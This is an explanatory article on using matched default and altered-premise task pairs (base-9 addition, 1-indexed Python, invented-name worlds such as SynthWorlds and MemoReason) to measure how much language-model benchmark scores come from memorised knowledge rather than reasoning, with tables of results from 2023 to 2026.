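# Controlling for memorised knowledge in language-model benchmarks with matched default and altered-premise tasks

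## What paired task versions are meant to separate

Paired task versions help measure how much of a language model's test score comes from memory. The test designer writes each task twice, once under the usual assumptions and once with a single condition changed, and compares the model's scores on the two versions.

Two-digit addition is the simplest case. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89: 7 and 2 make 9, 2 and 6 make 8, and nothing carries. In base 9 the same digits add up to 100. Base 9 has no digit above 8, so 7 and 2 make one nine and no units, which means writing 0 and carrying 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so there is another 0 to write and another 1 to carry. (To check: 27 in base 9 is two nines and seven, or 25 in ordinary numbers. 62 is six nines and two, or 56. And 25 + 56 is 81, which is nine nines.)

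The sum in base 10 is the *default version* of the task, which rests on assumptions that usually go unstated. The sum in base 9 is the *altered version*. The *stated premise*, a sentence in the task such as "all numbers are in base 9", turns the default version into the altered one. Two versions that differ only in the stated premise and its consequences form a *matched pair*. The *default answer*, here 89, is right in the default version and wrong in the altered one. The *gap* is accuracy on the default versions minus accuracy on the altered versions, in percentage points, so a model that gets 95% of the base-10 sums and 60% of the base-9 sums right has a gap of 35 points.

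A model that answers 89 in base 10 may have added the numbers or recalled the sum from its training data, and we can't tell which from the answer alone. Its answer in base 9 is better evidence of whether it can add, because recalling the base-10 sum would give the wrong result.

### Three forms of memorised knowledge

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a scoring metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school maths word problems, the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. An exact match gives a recalled answer the same credit as a derived one, so a high score may reflect memory instead of reasoning. Bean and colleagues warn that memorised partial answers and closely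 related information can undermine a result, as leaked test items can.

*Memorised knowledge* here means anything a model has stored from training that it can use instead of working out the answer. It takes three forms, which require different controls.

The crudest form of memorised knowledge is a particular question stored with its answer. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, partly because the tests required details that the problem statement left out.

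Models can also store facts about the world without storing any text word for word. *FictionalQA* (2025) measures the two kinds of memory separately. It tests verbatim memory by giving the model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest, and it tests factual memory by asking about facts that appeared in the model's training data only inside documents. Models very often learn the fact without being able to recite the passage, so a search for leaked text would miss much of what helps a model answer a question about, say, the Apollo programme.

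The remaining form is a procedure that works only under the usual conditions, such as adding column by column and carrying at ten. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gives examples from applied science. Its "trap tasks" change one condition of an ordinary problem so that the standard solution method no longer applies. The experimenters calculated in advance the wrong numbers that the standard method would give, and several models returned exactly those numbers. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations did so. Stored questions or facts don't explain that result very well, because the altered problem was new and the wrong answer came from a calculation.

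*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines "memorization" more narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of text that the model has seen. It uses "comprehension" for answers that come from learned associations and survive a paraphrase, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. In its example, one model has seen three GSM8K-style problems and another has seen 10,000. The first may still need reasoning to solve a fourth problem, while the second may solve the 10,001st by something closer to muscle memory, even though neither has seen the problem itself. The second case is not memorisation under these definitions, but it is memorised knowledge in the wider sense, because a habit built up over 10,000 similar problems may fail when a condition changes.

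Not all knowledge from training is suspect, however. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates factual knowledge, which is about named things (Barack Obama was president from 2009 to 2017), from domain-general knowledge, such as arithmetic, physical laws or what an election is. A test of reasoning usually has to let the model use domain-general knowledge. Working out a base-9 sum, for example, requires knowing what a base is.

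### The notation, and what scores to expect

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (first released in 2023, published in 2024), Wu, Qiu and colleagues write a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions under which the task takes place, which they call a world. For addition, x is the pair of numbers and w includes the base. If x = (27, 62), then f_w(x) is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in the text that models learn from.

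An ordinary benchmark varies the input x but keeps the world w fixed. For example, it gives the model sums that it ideally has not seen, always in base 10. The paired control varies w. The prompt describes the task, the input and the world, and the tester compares the model's output with the correct answer, f_w(x), in each world.

A model with a general procedure for addition, which takes the base as a setting, should score about equally well on the default and altered versions, provided the sums are equally hard. An error-prone model of this kind might get 70% on both, and the gap between its scores would still be about zero. A model whose procedure works only in base 10 should score high on the default version and very low on the altered one, because it keeps giving default answers such as 89.

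The score of a model that ignores the altered premise depends on which sums are chosen. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10, because no column reaches nine. Of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, 1,260 can be added without carrying, so a model that treated every sum as base 10 would score about 24% on a random selection. Wu and colleagues therefore kept only sums whose answers differ between the two bases, which lowers that model's expected score to zero.

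Actual models mostly fall between the two. In the eleven-task study for which Wu and colleagues devised the notation, the models of 2023 usually beat chance on the altered versions but did clearly worse than on the default ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, in varying proportions. This seems a more useful way to interpret a gap than treating it as evidence of only one or the other.

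The altered conditions need not be new to the model. People do write about base 9, and Wu and colleagues ask only that the conditions differ from the default. If a model has practised under the altered conditions, the gap between its default and altered scores will understate its dependence on practice. Memory can also raise the default score in more than one way. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model that recalls a stored answer without reasoning from one that reasons, but does so better when the names and dates are familiar. Either would produce a gap, so we cannot tell them apart by its size. The wrong answers are more informative, because a model that recalls stored answers should keep giving the default answer after the premise has changed, whereas one that reasons less well on unfamiliar material should make errors of many kinds.

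### Why new questions alone are not enough

Leaked questions can be replaced with new ones, which means a new x under the same w. This stops models from relying on stored questions, at least for a while. MuSiQue, a benchmark from 2021, was meant to consist of questions that models could not answer without reading the accompanying documents. Gu and colleagues point out that Llama-3.3-70B, a much later model, scores over 26% F1 (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) on these questions without the documents.

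Even when a question is entirely new, a model can still use the other two forms of memorised knowledge. The procedure for old base-10 sums also works on a new one, and memorised facts about Toronto can help with a new question about the city.

Test-makers can go further and write questions about people and places that do not exist, so that stored facts are no help. Gu and colleagues argue that the score is still not a clear measure of reasoning, whether the model fails or succeeds. If the model fails, the reasoning may have been too difficult, or the model may have lacked the background it normally draws on. Success shows that the model can answer these questions without that background, but not how much it relies on it the rest of the time.

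Suppose a model scores 60% on questions about fictional companies. Measuring how much familiarity helps also requires its score on the same questions about real companies. If that score is 62%, familiarity adds almost nothing. If it is 90%, anyone who judged the model's reasoning by the familiar questions would greatly overestimate it.

The two halves of a pair must also contain the same questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for using different passages and questions for its factual and fictional conditions. Models reportedly did worse on the fictional material, but the difference between the sets could account for the whole gap. A similar problem arises whenever a model does worse on new questions than on old ones of the same type. Bean and colleagues interpret such a drop on GSM8K as a likely sign of contamination. They may well be right, but the inference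 holds only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones.

Matched pairs also reduce the damage from a leaked default question. A leak inflates the only score in an ordinary benchmark, but in a matched pair it inflates the default score and not the altered one, so it shows up in the gap between the two scores, which the tester is measuring. This works only while the altered versions stay out of the training data, and they too can leak once published.

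### Other meanings of "counterfactual"

Many papers call the altered version "counterfactual". The word has at least two other meanings in research on language models, and results for one meaning do not apply to another.

One kind of counterfactual question is about how things would have gone if some event had been different, such as what would have happened to European trade if a certain canal had never opened. *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a benchmark paper, poses open-ended questions of this kind and gives the best of its six models, GPT-5.5, a final score of 64.62. Such questions change an event but rely on the usual workings of the world. To trace the effects of the missing canal, for example, a model has to draw on what it knows about trade and shipping. Wu and colleagues contrast these imagined events, which are still possible in the default world, with their own altered task versions,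 which change the world's conditions. A low score on what-if questions may therefore reflect too little knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of the problem that matched pairs address.

The other use comes from tests for social bias. For example, the tester changes only the patient's gender in a medical question and checks whether the model's diagnosis changes. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines such experiments on questions where the edited attribute should make no difference. Like a matched pair, these tests compare two outputs after one edit, but a changed output counts against the model because the correct answer stays the same. In an altered-premise task, the edit normally changes the correct answer, so a model that repeats its earlier output is wrong.

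### Ways of altering a task, and what makes a pair valid

There are three main ways to make the altered version:

- Change a rule of the task, such as the number base or the starting position of the pieces in chess.
- Replace real names and facts with invented ones, as SynthWorlds does with people and cities, while keeping the relations between them.
- Put new values into a familiar problem, or change a small condition in it so that the usual method no longer gives the right answer.

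They bear on different forms of memorised knowledge. Renaming Toronto removes the benefit of stored facts about Toronto and leaves every stored procedure intact, while a change of base does roughly the reverse. New values in a familiar problem mainly defeat stored answers. (Strictly, in the notation of Wu and colleagues, new values alone change x and not w.)

Whichever way the tester chooses, a gap is evidence about memory only if four conditions hold. First, a reader must be able to solve the altered version from its text alone, without needing a fact that the premise has made uncertain. Second, the two versions must be equally hard. The pair at the start of this section does poorly on this condition, because it involves no carrying in base 10 and two carries in base 9. Third, the model must have accepted the premise rather than overlooked the sentence about base 9 and returned to its usual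 answer. Fourth, the gap must be larger than the effect of any rewording, since models sometimes change their answers after an edit that doesn't change the meaning.

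## The case for changing a rule of the task

Changing a rule is the most direct way to test whether a model relies on a stored procedure. Wu and colleagues show in the slides for their study that the steps of addition are the same in every base and only the answers change. A new base therefore rules out both remembered sums and any method that assumes base 10, whereas new base-10 sums rule out only the remembered ones.

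Rule changes also make testing easier. A short program can compute both the default and altered answers to any number of sums, so the tester can easily see which mistakes come from the old rule. The altered task needs no new facts, since a model that can add in base 10 already knows the digits used in base 9 (0 to 8) and how to carry.

Wu and colleagues care whether a model can add in base 9 mainly because it is a sign of how general the model's ability is. They consider the objection that people are bad at base 9 too, and reply that people could work it out given enough time, so they have the ability even if a timed test wouldn't show it. This is a hypothesis, since they tested no people. The same argument applies to a model that has to answer at once, because it is also taking a timed test and may have an ability that the test doesn't show.

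### Four of the eleven tasks

In 2023 the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2. All four models are now obsolete, but their scores are useful as history and as examples of the gap between default and altered tasks. On most tasks, each model answered both with and without an instruction to think step by step. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of GPT-4, which was the strongest model overall.

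| Task | Default, direct | Altered, direct | Default, step by step | Altered, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 8 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 98.2 | 60.2 |
| Addition in base 9 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Addition in base 11 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 98.2 | 56.5 |
| Addition in base 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 98.2 | 74.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | 58.4 | 18.6 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a program | 82.5 | 40.5 | not tested | not tested |
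| Judging chess openings | 73.8 | 50.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in SET | 100.0 | 21.0 | 100.0 | 61.0 |

For addition, the researchers drew 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 76.6 points lower in base 9 than in base 10. Working step by step reduced the gap to 59.6 points but made GPT-4 considerably worse in base 8. The other models did far worse than GPT-4. With step-by-step working, GPT-3.5 scored 99.0% in base 10 but 9.8% in base 9, and Claude and PaLM 2 both scored below 1% in base 9.

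The programming task changes how Python numbers the items in a list. Python starts from 0, so item 1 of the list "a", "b", "c" is "b". The researchers described an invented language, ThonPy, that starts from 1 and is otherwise the same as Python, so item 1 is "a". The change can also affect later steps in a program. For example, sorting "ab" and "ba" by the character at position 1 puts "ba" first in Python, which compares the second letters, but "ab" first in ThonPy, which compares the first letters.

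GPT-4 had to predict what programs would print, using 113 test cases whose output differs between the two languages. It also had to write programs for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short coding problems. Its success rate across all 164 fell by 19 points, from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems whose original solution fails under the new numbering, it fell by 42 points. An ordinary Python solution to any of the other 111 passes in both languages, so including them makes the drop look much smaller.

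In the chess task, GPT-4 had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, either in ordinary chess or with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. In ordinary chess, a knight can't reach g3 on the first move, but after the swap, the knight on f1 can. Each of the 400 openings was chosen to be legal under exactly one of the two setups, so the correct answer always flips. If GPT-4 had judged the altered openings as ordinary chess, with its usual 87.8% accuracy, it would have scored about 12%. It scored 53.6%, so it was not simply applying the ordinary rules, but this is close to the 50% expected from guessing. It may have used the old setup for some openings and the new one for others, or it may have guessed. It could identify where the swapped pieces stood, but apparently couldn't use that to judge the moves.

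SET is a card game in which every card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols from one to three. Three cards form a set if, on each attribute, they are all the same or all different. The altered version changes only the rule for number, so that exactly two of the three cards must have the same number. The model saw twelve cards, two of them marked as part of a set, and had to find the third. If one marked card shows two open green ovals and the other shows one solid green diamond, the symbols on the third card must be striped green squiggles in either version. The card must have three squiggles under the usual rule, and one or two under the altered rule.

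This change is small, since three of the four attributes work as before. When GPT-4 answered directly, its score fell from 100% on the default task to 21% on the altered one. Working step by step raised the altered score to 61%, the largest improvement in the table, so a good part of the gap came from having to answer at once.

In a harder variant, GPT-4 had to find all three cards itself, and it scored 15% under the usual rule and 3% under the altered one. This 12-point gap looks much better than one of 39 points, but only because the model could hardly do the task under either rule. Rule changes are informative when the default score is high.

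Results on the other tasks varied widely. Working step by step, GPT-4 lost only 6 to 10 points when it had to find the main subject and verb in English sentences with a changed word order. Its accuracy dropped from 98% to 9% when it had to place objects in a room with the compass directions rotated by 180 degrees.

### Worked examples and the continuum

To test whether a better prompt could close the gap in addition, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 solved sums in the relevant base, with every carry written out. In base 8, a single example raised its accuracy from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, accuracy rose from 38.6% with no examples to 48.1% with one and 88.4% with sixteen. In bases 11 and 16, one example made GPT-4 much worse, possibly because these bases use letters as digits, but with sixteen it reached 86.9% and 88.7%. Even with sixteen examples, accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 was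 still 11 to 13 points lower than in base 10.

The researchers point out that the improvement was levelling off and conclude that more examples alone would probably not remove the gap. That is plausible for base 9, where going from eight to sixteen examples added less than 3 points, but less clear for base 11, where the same step added 7.

But the examples also removed about four-fifths of the base-9 gap. Sixteen sums are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the ability it needed, and the original gap partly measured whether the prompt elicited that ability. A gap measured with a single prompt without examples therefore shows what the model tends to do, but may be weaker evidence of what it can do.

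The researchers also found that default and altered scores tend to rise and fall together. When they lengthened the sums from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. SET was harder under both rules when the model had to find more of the cards. GPT-4 was more likely to get a chord right on a retuned guitar if it got that chord right on a normally tuned one. Models that did better on the default version of a task usually did better on the altered one.

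This pattern is the main reason they describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They argue that if the model's ability on the default task were pure recitation, it should not predict performance under a new rule, and that ordinary benchmarks are therefore still useful. They think the slower decline in base 10 suggests that memory was helping there, since a longer sum is no harder for a model that remembers the answer.

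The correlation is weaker evidence of a shared ability than it looks, though. A four-digit sum has more columns than a shorter one, so any method will produce more errors on it. Scores in base 10 and base 9 would fall together even if the model used unrelated methods for the two bases. Better evidence of a shared ability is that most of the altered scores were well above chance. The pattern also had exceptions. In the compass task, GPT-4 had the best default score and the largest drop, while PaLM 2 started lower and handled the changes best.

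### When the altered rule is familiar

A rule can differ from the default and still be common in the training data. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, whether it answered directly or worked step by step, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the default, base 10.

The compass task gives a cleaner comparison. Its default version places north at the top of the screen, with the vertical coordinate increasing downwards, as in most image software. Swapping north and south reverses the vertical axis and swapping east and west reverses the horizontal axis, so the two changes are equally large. But several popular plotting libraries already use a vertical axis that increases upwards. With step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 71% after the north–south swap and 23% after the east–west swap. PaLM 2 scored higher after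 the north–south swap (95%) than on the default version (84%).

The guitar results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Many guitarists lower the bottom string from E to D, a tuning known as drop-D. Of the five altered tunings that Wu and colleagues tried, drop-D gave GPT-4 its best score, 25.8%, against 42.5% in the standard tuning. The next-best tuning, which raises the second-lowest string from A to B, scored 24.2%, a difference of only two chords out of the 120 tested per tuning. Stronger evidence comes from the tuning that raises the bottom string from E to F. GPT-4 scored 12.5% in that tuning, although it moves the string by only a semitone, half as far as drop-D.

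Except in drop-D, scores on the guitar and ukulele also generally fell as the tunings moved further from the standard one. The researchers found a similar effect in logic problems they had not altered. They asked each model which premises were true, then checked which problems it solved. The models did better when they had rated more of the premises as true, and when the correct verdict on the conclusion matched their prior judgment of it. Neither factor should affect a model that reasons only from the premises.

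A tester who wants to measure how much a model depends on practice should choose an unfamiliar rule or, better, several rules that change the task by about the same amount but differ in how common they are. With only one altered score, the tester can't separate the effect of a rule's familiarity from the effect of how much it changes the task.

### Translating the altered task back

A model can also solve the altered version of a task by converting it back to the default version. Suppose it has memorised a logic problem about dogs, and the altered version replaces the dogs with headphones. Wu and colleagues note that the model could change every "headphones" back to "dogs" and give the answer it remembers, which is still correct because the logical structure is the same. They suspect this is why scores on the altered logic problems were fairly high (82.7% for GPT-4, against 98.8% on the originals).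 In the drawing task, where the model wrote code to draw objects upside down or on their side, it could similarly draw the object normally and rotate the result. The prompt forbade that, but the researchers found no good way to forbid swapping words.

No single substitution correctly translates every program from 1-based to 0-based indexing. Subtracting 1 from every index gives wrong results in ThonPy because the new numbering applies to lists, tuples and strings but not to dictionaries, which look up entries by a label. If a dictionary stores 8 under the label 1, asking for entry 1 still gives 8. Negative indices, which count from the end, also keep their old meaning. When a program asks for item *i* of *x*, the model has to know what kind of object *x* is and whether *i* is negative, and it may have to follow the program to find out. Some built-in functions change too. For example, a range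 with no stated starting point now begins at 1 but ends where it did before. To translate a program correctly, the model therefore has to work out what the new rule does at each step.

Number bases fall somewhere in between. The researchers group them with indexing, as changes that require an understanding of the altered world. Yet a model can convert 27 and 62 from base 9 to base 10, add them there and convert the result back. This shows that it knows what base 9 is, but not that its method of adding works outside base 10, which is what the test was meant to measure. Models that write out long workings before they answer have plenty of space to do these conversions.

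Translation and familiarity both make the gap smaller, so a small gap is hard to interpret, and small gaps have become more common. Neither effect is a reason to dismiss a large gap.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

On short problems, the best models do almost as well on altered tasks as on default ones. The clearest evidence comes from *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven models on programs in a small language similar to C. The models were given formal rules for what each symbol does and asked for the final value of every variable. One altered version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + means subtract and < means greater than. Another replaces the symbols with characters from a rare ancient script.

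The two alterations are useful together because new characters remove the help that familiar symbols give, while swapped symbols contradict what the model has learned. If swapping lowers performance more than new characters do, unfamiliarity alone does not explain the drop.

Swapping symbols lowered most models' scores far more than using new characters did. On short programs written by people, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 100% under the usual rules, 84% with new characters and 41% with swapped symbols. GPT-5-mini, released later in 2025, scored 99%, 94% and 79%. The older GPT-4o-mini, asked to reason step by step, fell from 78% to 2% when the symbols were swapped. From the oldest of these three small OpenAI models to the newest, the drop from swapped symbols shrank from 76 points to 59 and then to 20 on the same test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100%, 94% and 97%, a drop of only 3 points with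 swapped symbols.

The size of the drop also depended on the notation used for the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues stated them in two notations, one of which breaks each computation into smaller steps. The scores above are for the coarser notation. QwQ 32B, an open model, scored 98% under the usual rules in both. When the symbols were swapped, its score on the same programs fell by 27 points to 71% in the coarser notation and by 91 points to 7% in the finer one.

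The large gaps return on long programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the usual rules and 26% with swapped symbols, while GPT-5-mini scored 51% and 14%. The number of execution steps is probably not the main reason, because a middle group of programs, with a median of 106 lines, runs for almost as many steps (a median of 180, against 190), and Gemini lost only 9 points on it. The machine-generated programs are much longer and more deeply nested.

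A model can also translate a program with these swaps back into an ordinary one with the same result, by exchanging every + with −, every < with >, and so on. Gemini may have scored 97% on short programs by following the new rules directly or by rewriting the programs first. Either would be an achievement beyond GPT-4o-mini, but only following the rules directly would show that the model's usual procedure adapts to new rules.

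In a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on a simpler task, predicting whether a program would run or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. The gaps persisted, but their order reversed. On human-written programs, the median drop was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with new ones.

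The design of the task may explain much of this. Each valid program has five broken copies, with errors such as a misplaced "break" command or a division by zero. The new symbols replace every command and operator, while the swap changes the meaning of a symbol involved in only one of the five errors, division by zero. Programs with that error make up a sixth of the total, so a model that got all of them wrong and nothing else would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27. For two of the three, swapping still lowered scores more than new symbols did, as in the earlier study. The higher median for new symbols comes largely from weaker models.

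Small models trained by reinforcement learning, here by rewarding correct final answers, also score much lower when a rule is changed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics and then tested them on problems with a false rule written in. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. One altered problem states that average speed is time divided by distance and describes a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours. The model divided distance by time as usual and answered 60.

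This is not definitive evidence that the models recite instead of reasoning, though Chen and colleagues treat it as such. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems from only a subset of the ordinary ones, so the two scores don't come from matched pairs. Chen and colleagues also report no scores on the altered problems for the models before training, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning narrowed or widened the gap.

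Some of the altered rules are also doubtful. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. But one published example redefines the number of divisors of 12 with a formula that gives 5, and the model is marked wrong for answering 6. Twelve has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). A test can change a convention, such as the number base, by announcing a new one, but it can't change how many numbers divide 12, so a model that answers 6 may have reasoned correctly.

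## The case for replacing real names and facts with invented ones

Changing a rule doesn't change the facts a model has memorised, which help most with questions about particular people, places and events. A tester can remove that help by replacing only the names and dates while keeping the rules and the structure of the documents and the question. For example, "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes the same question about Derek Veylan, an invented person, and the accompanying documents describe his birthplace instead of Vancouver. In this kind of pair, the documents as a whole supply the premise, without any single sentence stating it.

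The main argument for using invented names and facts is that the altered task requires no new skill. Adding in base 9 requires a model to carry at nine, which it may seldom have practised. To answer a question about the invented Derek Veylan, a model finds his birthplace and then whom that place is named after, just as it would for Ryan Reynolds. The altered task also resembles ordinary work, since a company's internal files describe people and products unfamiliar to the model. If the invented names leak into training data, a program can generate new ones.

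The benchmarks SynthWorlds (October 2025) and MemoReason (September 2026) do this on a large scale. Models do better with real names in both, but the results conflict on whether this advantage remains when the model has all the text it needs.

### How SynthWorlds builds two parallel worlds

Gu and colleagues took a densely connected part of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, such as "Ryan Reynolds, place of birth, Vancouver". They used a language model to rename every entity whose label begins with a capital letter, and left common nouns such as "dog" and "oxygen" unchanged.

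Each new name must suit the type of thing it labels, so a river gets a name that sounds like a river's. Names that derive from one another must also stay linked. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, becomes Altheon Metronis. All dates shift by 39 years, which preserves the intervals between them and keeps parents older than their children. The researchers left out other numbers, such as heights and populations, because a height of 8,848 metres would identify Everest even under an invented name.

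A language model then wrote the documents, starting with the invented world so that it could use only the facts it was given. If it had started with Austria, it might have added something it had memorised about Vienna. A model then put the real names back, so that each document exists in two versions with the same sentences. Finally, a model was told the names in the invented documents were false and tried to guess each document's real subject. The researchers threw out every document whose subject it identified. This produced two sets of more than 6,000 documents, which together cost about $372.

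Each of the 1,200 questions combines two to four facts from different documents. A reviewer checked 30 pairs of questions and found nothing wrong, but 30 is too few to rule out faults in, say, one pair in twenty. Some errors got through. One published question about the real world asks when somebody began living in "Arathon", which looks like an invented name that the conversion missed. One invented encyclopaedia is called *The Midnight Library*, which is also the title of a 2020 novel.

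### What happens when the model gets the documents

Gu and colleagues asked the questions under four conditions. The model had no documents (a closed-book test), the results of one search, the results of repeated searches with reasoning in between, or ten documents that included all the necessary ones. The table gives F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, first with real names and then with invented ones.

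| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated searches | All needed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 24.4 | 54.3 / 38.1 | 88.1 / 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 / 0.6 | 37.3 / 17.2 | 46.8 / 38.3 | 75.4 / 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 / 1.6 | 41.0 / 20.2 | 30.7 / 18.4 | 66.4 / 76.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6 / 1.8 | 43.5 / 22.1 | 38.3 / 23.6 | 73.6 / 82.8 |

The closed-book scores confirm that the renaming works. Using memory alone, the models score about 20 points on the real-world version and almost nothing on the invented one.

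One might expect a search to shrink the gap, since it gives the model information that it would otherwise have to remember. Instead the gap grew slightly for all four models, from 21.4 to 25.4 points for GPT-5-mini. Much of the reason lies in the search tool, which itself uses a language model to index the documents. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results contained 56% of the necessary documents in the real world and only 45% in the invented one. Repeated searches narrowed the gap to 16.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.5 for Gemini. (The two GPT-OSS models had trouble with the format of the repeated searches. Their scores fell with real names and barely changed with invented ones.)

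When given all the needed documents, the models scored 2.0 to 10.3 points higher with invented names than with real ones. The gains exceed the margin of error for three of the four models, the exception being GPT-5-mini with its 2-point gain. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model remembers about real people distracts it from the text.

The result is different on a second task, in which the model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links, it reached the target in 50.8% of cases with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. Showing it the full text of each page raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%, which leaves a gap of 21.7 points. The text of the current page helps less here because the model has to guess what the linked pages contain. A model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that the Ghent page leads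 towards Brussels. In 35% of steps, GPT-5-mini's written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page, even with the page text available.

However, part of that gap may come from the names themselves. A reader who has never heard of the "Hugo Award for Best Novella" can still tell from the name what the award is for, but can infer much less from its invented counterpart, "The Storyteller's Legacy". Renaming therefore removes some information from the text as well as keeping the model from using memorised knowledge.

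### How MemoReason turns real texts into templates

Tighidet and colleagues start from existing texts instead of a database. They took 100 excerpts, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, and marked the names, numbers and dates that a program could replace. They then wrote rules for each excerpt that any replacement has to obey:

- Sums must still add up. If the original has fourteen casualties, 9 of them injured and 5 dead, the new total must equal the sum of the new parts.
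- Events must stay in order.
- Numbers must stay within a plausible range, so that nobody lives to 800.
- A number in front of a plural noun must be at least 2.

A standard optimisation program finds numbers that satisfy all the rules at once. A language model proposes the names, and the researchers check Wikipedia and the web to make sure nothing with those names exists. Each template gives ten invented variants.

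One of the published variants is recognisably the introduction to Wikipedia's article on France. It replaces the liberation of France in 1944 and the Fifth Republic in 1958 with the liberation of "Velanthor" in 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The task is to calculate the number of years between the two events, which is 14 for France and 11 for Velanthor, and the subtraction is equally easy in both. But the example also shows how hard it is to replace names without side effects, because the variant calls the Stability Council "a semi-presidential system", a description that fits a republic better than a council.

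Every excerpt has twelve questions, one for each combination of four skills and three kinds of answer. The skills are copying a stated fact, arithmetic, working with dates, and other inferences. The answer may change with the names and numbers, as in the Velanthor question, stay the same, or be missing from the text, in which case the model should decline to answer.

### Results for nine models

The table shows each model's gap in percentage points. "Reasoning" combines arithmetic, dates and other inferences. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

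| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Copying, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 8.1* | 9.3* | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.0* | 7.8* | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8* | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 7.8* | 6.0 | 6.0* |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0* | 7.0* | 3.3* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.6* | 5.0* | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6* | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 6.5* | 4.2* | 0.5 |
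| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.5* | 5.4* | 4.2* |

On reasoning questions whose answers change, all nine models lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, although they differ greatly in ability. Over all twelve questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.3% on the invented texts and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct 66.4%. The losses were generally largest on inferences that involve neither arithmetic nor dates, ranging from 7.4 to 15.7 points. Tighidet and colleagues point out that arithmetic is very common in training material, and that questions about dates, though much rarer, tend to resemble one another. Other inferences are more varied, which makes them harder to answer by following a familiar pattern.

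The overall gaps look much smaller, between 1.3 and 5.3 points, because two-thirds of the questions have an answer that stays the same or is missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points over all the questions, but from 97% to 89% on reasoning questions with new answers.

The models seem to do worse mainly when the answer itself changes, rather than whenever the text is unfamiliar. Only three of the nine clearly did worse on questions whose answers stayed the same, even though those questions came with the same invented text. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different questions, and those with fixed answers may be easier for other reasons.

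At most 3.2% of any model's wrong answers on the reasoning questions were the default answer, so the gap can't be mainly due to models recalling the real answer and giving it where it no longer applies. But memory can still widen the gap by helping models on the default version. A model that half remembers the history of France can use that memory as well as reasoning to reach 14, or to notice that it has made a mistake, but it has only reasoning to help it reach 11.

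### Copying a fact from the text

The results on the copying questions are the most puzzling, because these questions require no reasoning and the answer is in the text. Judging by the error counts Tighidet and colleagues report, GPT-OSS-120B answered all 100 questions with real names correctly but got 78 of the 1,000 with invented names wrong.

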